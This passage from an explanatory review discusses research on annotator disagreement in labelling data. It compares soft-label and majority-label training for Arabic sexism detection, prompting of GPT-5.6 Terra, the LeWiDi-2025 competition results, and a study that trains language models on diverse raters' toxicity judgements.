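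But the overall scores combine two larger effects that nearly cancel out. The next table shows how much each encoder's distance from the annotators' votes changed compared with majority-label training. A negative number means the model came closer to the votes.

| Encoder and method | Contested comments | Unanimous comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT, soft labels | −0.258 | +0.104 | −0.007 |
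| AraBERT, soft labels | −0.214 | +0.078 | −0.011 |
| MARBERT, separate predictions | −0.086 | +0.004 | −0.024 |
| AraBERT, separate predictions | −0.023 | −0.006 | −0.012 |

Soft labels helped on contested comments and hurt on unanimous ones. This also happened in most of the tests on single dialects, but the effects reversed with one encoder on Egyptian comments.

The overall changes are smaller than in the previous table because the researchers first averaged each model's predictions over three training runs. Averaging probably makes a model trained on majority labels less overconfident, since the runs disagree about borderline comments. An engineer might therefore get much of the benefit of soft labels by training a majority-label model several times and averaging its predictions.

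Soft labels seem to work mainly by moving predictions towards the middle. Suppose a model lowers its prediction from 95% to 80% for every comment it considers sexist. If two of three annotators called a comment sexist, the distance falls from 0.57 to 0.27. If all three did, it rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The gain and the loss are equal, so the average would improve only if more than half of these comments were contested. The real encoders gained over twice as much on each contested comment as they lost on each unanimous one, but there were about twice as many unanimous comments.

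A model could avoid this trade-off if it could identify contested comments, but none of the models did so reliably. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best encoder was less certain about the contested one only 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a simple model based only on which words appeared reached 60%. Some soft-label encoders also predicted far too much disagreement. One marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested, when only 25% were. A website could not rely on these models to find contested comments for people to review. Zhang and colleagues had similar difficulty predicting which chatbot replies would divide annotators.

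Soft labels may do less harm when the ambiguity is easy to see. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels improved predictions for ambiguous images and mostly did no harm on clear ones. A badly written 4 looks ambiguous, but a comment's wording may give little sign that three people will disagree about it.

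### Asking a language model how people would vote

Bazaid and Zubiaga also gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and four language models designed for Arabic. They imitated the three methods by prompting these models, without training them. In separate prompts, they asked whether a comment was sexist, how many of three annotators would call it sexist, and what one particular annotator would say, given eight of that person's earlier answers.

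Asking for the number of votes helped GPT-5.6 Terra on both measures. On the mixed set of comments, its match with the majority rose from 0.799 to 0.809, and its distance from the votes fell from 0.467 to 0.398. The same question made the Arabic models worse at matching the majority in 15 of 16 tests. One model answered "3" for almost every comment, and another often gave numbers above three. Asking the Arabic models to imitate a particular annotator made them worse at predicting that person's answers in 9 of 12 tests. So a method that works for one model may fail with another that can't answer the question properly.

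Models with similar scores also made opposite mistakes. When the task was only to classify comments as sexist or not, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 and the better encoder scored 0.771. GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged comments that annotators considered acceptable, such as religious advice about modest dress. The encoders more often missed sexism that contained no insult, such as a comment that a wife's duty is to obey and raise the children.

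These mistakes affected some annotators more than others. Two of the three Moroccan annotators called just over half of the comments sexist, and GPT-5.6 Terra matched their labels 83% to 85% of the time. It matched the third annotator, who called 35% of the comments sexist, only 73% of the time. The encoders matched all three about equally often. A company that looked only at the overall score would choose GPT-5.6 Terra without realising that it matched one annotator much less often than the others.

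### Predicting individuals

*LeWiDi* is a series of competitions on learning from disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams predicted the spread of answers, each annotator's answer, or both. The organisers stopped using cross-entropy, a common measure of error, because earlier research had found that it can rank models counterintuitively.

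The table compares Opt-ICL, the overall winner on both tasks, with a baseline that always gave the most common answer or spread of answers from the training data. Lower scores are better, but the scales differ, so scores can be compared only within the same row and task.

| What annotators judged | Items | Spread: Opt-ICL | Spread: baseline | Individuals: Opt-ICL | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
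| How sarcastic a reply is | 7,036 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| How similar in meaning two questions are | 500 | 1.200 | 3.231 | 0.119 | 0.362 |
| Whether one text follows from another (VariErr) | 500 | 0.449 | 0.595 | 0.270 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL further trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets that contained disagreement, then on each of the competition's datasets. To predict an annotator's answer, it gave the model as many of that person's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. It then combined the individual predictions to estimate the spread of answers. All three top teams estimated the spread this way, so predicting individuals can be a good way to predict a group.

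For Opt-ICL, people's earlier answers helped a lot, but their demographic details hardly helped. Another team, which used a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity did help.

Predicting individuals was much harder in some datasets than in others. For irony, which had 506 annotators, Opt-ICL got 29% of answers wrong, compared with 32% for the baseline, and no other team clearly beat the baseline. The two smallest datasets each had four annotators, who labelled all 500 items and explained their choices in writing. On these, the team twinhter used a smaller model and predicted individuals better than Opt-ICL, with scores of 0.080 and 0.124. The top teams on these datasets used the written explanations, which most datasets don't have.

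Choosing a training method to suit the scoring also helped. One team tied with Opt-ICL for first place in predicting the spread of irony judgements after training its models to minimise the same distance that the organisers used for scoring. The team also averaged several models and created extra training data, which may have contributed to the result.

The competition is weaker evidence about the training methods. Each team combined its method with a different model and different data, so a team with a worse method could have won by using a better model. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't show how well the systems would predict a new annotator's labels.

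### Changing who rates and how

These experiments test whether models can predict people's judgements, but engineers also use such judgements to change how chatbots behave. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied who gave the ratings, how detailed the ratings were, and how they handled disagreement between raters.

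The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety filter, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants used five-point scales to rate qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Each of the 1,761 replies had about three raters, who gave differing ratings in 85% of cases.

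Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression that estimates odds, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the size of the rating.

The researchers then used the ratings to train seven language models, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' replies. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

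The rating scale and the way disagreement was handled had larger effects. The table shows how much each version lowered toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority rating for each reply | 0.158 |
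| First person's rating for each reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than using majority ratings, and that five-point ratings did 22% better than two-point ones. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety, and that including more views makes models safer.

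Differences in the amount of training data could explain part of these results. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but a method that keeps one rating per reply has at most 1,761. Only about 260 replies had unanimous ratings, so it isn't surprising that training on those alone achieved so little. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings. A fairer test would give every method the same number of examples.

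Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping all of them, even though averaging hides disagreement. Ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, just like two ratings of 3. This also casts some doubt on the claim that preserving disagreement is what matters. Unlike a majority label, an average lets a strong dissenter move the result, and this may be enough to explain most of the benefit.

The choice of training method made a bigger difference than the treatment of disagreement. The main experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In models trained to reduce toxicity and improve emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, which has the model write several replies and rewards the better ones, lowered it by only 0.020. That gap of 0.139 is larger than the 0.084 gap between keeping all ratings and using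 majority ratings.

Lower toxicity is a sensible goal, but it doesn't show that a model represents the people who rated the replies. Neither do the comparisons between groups. GPT-4o-mini may have scored models trained on White participants' ratings higher for emotional awareness because its standards are closer to theirs. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but Black participants might still have preferred the models trained on their own ratings. To find out, researchers would need to have each group score the models.

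### Votes, reactions and acceptance

Three annotators are too few to show how a community would judge a comment. If 30% of people disagree with the rest about a comment, three people chosen at random will still be unanimous 37% of the time. A model that correctly predicts a 70–30 split then loses points for not being certain. Having so few annotators could therefore account for some of the harm that soft labels did on unanimous comments.

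None of these studies tested majority labels against a method that gives more weight to reliable annotators or to the people a decision affects. The closest is Ali and colleagues' comparison of demographic groups, which in effect gives one group all the weight.

None of these experiments used people's spontaneous reactions, so it is also unclear whether the results apply to a learner that watches people instead of asking them questions. Someone who labels a comment as sexist when asked might scroll past it at home, and someone who wouldn't might leave the discussion because of it. People also rarely react to the same thing in the same circumstances, so a learner may not have three reactions to count.

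They also did not ask whether people would accept the systems' decisions. Xu and Jurgens find that in most tests of fairness in this field, researchers report gaps between groups without saying what result would be fair. Asking about acceptance can give different results from counting which answers come first, because answers that rarely come first may still be acceptable to most people, as in the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues.

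Dina might accept removing the comment that Amal and Badr consider sexist if she thought the website's rules were fair, or Amal and Badr might accept leaving it up with a warning. Their labels don't show which outcomes each of them would accept.
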